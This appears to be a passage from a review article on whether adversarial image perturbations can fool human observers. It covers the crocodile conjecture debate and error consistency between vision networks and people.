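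Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network barely affected people. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same size limit, did not work either. Size alone therefore cannot explain the result, and the adversarially trained network must have learned patterns that people also use. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on a very brief glimpse.

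However, these perturbations were not tiny. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total length of the change,

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}\le 30$$

where δᵢ is the change to pixel value i. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, spreading this evenly over the 150,528 values of the image gives 30/√150,528 ≈ 0.077 for each, or about 20 steps out of 255. The limit also allows much larger changes in a few places, for example to draw an eye or a wing. Gaziv and colleagues call the perturbations small because they are well below the typical difference between two natural photographs.

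If the altered picture contains the features of a bird, "bird" may be a reasonable answer rather than a mistake. A similar problem can arise even at the usual limit of 8 steps. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks on one robust system often changed what the pictures looked like to people too. Standard tests count every such case as a failure of the model. The observation was informal and made on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, and the note presents no experiment with participants.

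### What counts as an adversarial example

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that nobody has found an adversarial example for human vision. By their standard, an attacker must be able to take any picture the observer recognises and, with a tiny perturbation, make the observer assign it to any other chosen class, as attackers can with ordinary networks. Their example is a photograph of bananas that a ResNet-50 classifies as a crocodile after each pixel value is changed by at most 1% of the brightness range. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change of that size could make a person do the same.

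They also say they would be proved wrong if people looked directly at the altered bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and, when asked to choose between "banana" and "crocodile", answered "crocodile".

The 2018 experiment does not meet this standard. The perturbations were more than ten times too large, the viewing time was too short, and the pictures extended well beyond the centre of gaze. People were right only about 75% of the time to begin with, and they chose between similar things, such as cabbage and broccoli. The later experiments each meet some of the conditions. Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest change was 0.8% of the brightness range, but people did not mistake the object. Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers to dissimilar categories, but their perturbations had a total length of 30, and the 1% limit allows only about 3.9.

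Elsayed and colleagues use a broader definition, in which an adversarial example is an input that someone designed to cause a mistake. The perturbation does not have to be imperceptible, since changing a person's answer necessarily changes something the person perceives. The definition also can't depend on disagreement with people, because then no adversarial example for people could exist. Elsayed and colleagues treat the label that people give the original picture as the truth, and assume that a small perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. Their images qualify under this definition, and they describe the images as a new class of illusions that people and machines share.

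The two sides largely agree on the experimental results, and each concedes part of the other's case. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that their images generally do not fool people who have time to look. Wichmann and Geirhos accept that perturbations of intermediate size are more than arbitrary noise to people, and that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether adversarial examples for humans exist.

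Researchers also disagree about whether to call adversarial images illusions. Wichmann and Geirhos accept that a true human adversarial example might count as a new type of illusion, but they deny that known illusions are adversarial examples. The Kanizsa triangle depends on a particular arrangement of notched discs, and adding a faint pattern to an arbitrary photograph won't produce it. The effect of the 2018 images also usually fades when people look longer at them, whereas the Müller-Lyer lines keep looking unequal however long a person studies them.

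The lack of known examples is only limited evidence that people have none, because they would be hard to find. An attacker can use a network's gradients to find the most damaging change, but human answers vary from trial to trial and provide no gradients. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people with unlimited viewing time might still be vulnerable to perturbations that do not transfer from present networks. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that any classifier that makes some errors on noisy images will also have adversarial examples. Even if this applies to people, the images that fool them may differ from those that fool networks, and the changes may be too large to satisfy the crocodile test.

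### Whether people and models make the same errors

Two observers can be equally accurate and fail on completely different pictures. Error consistency measures how often they are right or wrong on the same ones, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{observed}}-c_{\text{expected}}}{1-c_{\text{expected}}}$$

If two observers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% of pictures and both wrong on 4%, so their expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Error consistency ignores which wrong answers they gave, so some researchers also measure misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers give the same label when both are wrong.

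Wichmann and Geirhos describe a comparison of 52 networks with 90 people on distorted pictures. The best networks came close to human accuracy, and two exceeded it overall. But even the most human-like network had only about half the error consistency with people that people had with one another.

Averages like these may combine distortions that people handle easily with others that make a picture unrecognisable. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore reanalysed the data by grouping distortions according to how much they lowered human accuracy, excluding the hardest group, where people were at chance. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers under mild distortion, but the order reversed under strong distortion, where convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero for blur and random noise.

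Models trained with language were the most consistently human-like across both levels, but none agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. Those models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, so the result does not cover newer systems that answer questions about pictures. The human data are also limited, with four participants for each distortion at each strength. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion may leave enough texture and shape for different strategies to produce the same errors. If so, similar errors do not prove similar processing.

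The same caution applies to Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations. A network may share enough features with people that changes designed using it also affect them, even if its boundaries between categories are in different places. Reznik and colleagues looked for such differences using pictures that pairs of adversarially trained networks classified differently. On pictures made to split two other networks, each of the four networks predicted people's choices better than chance but worse than other people's answers did. This partial agreement is compatible with both the large effects that Gaziv and colleagues found and the many images on which networks and people disagree.
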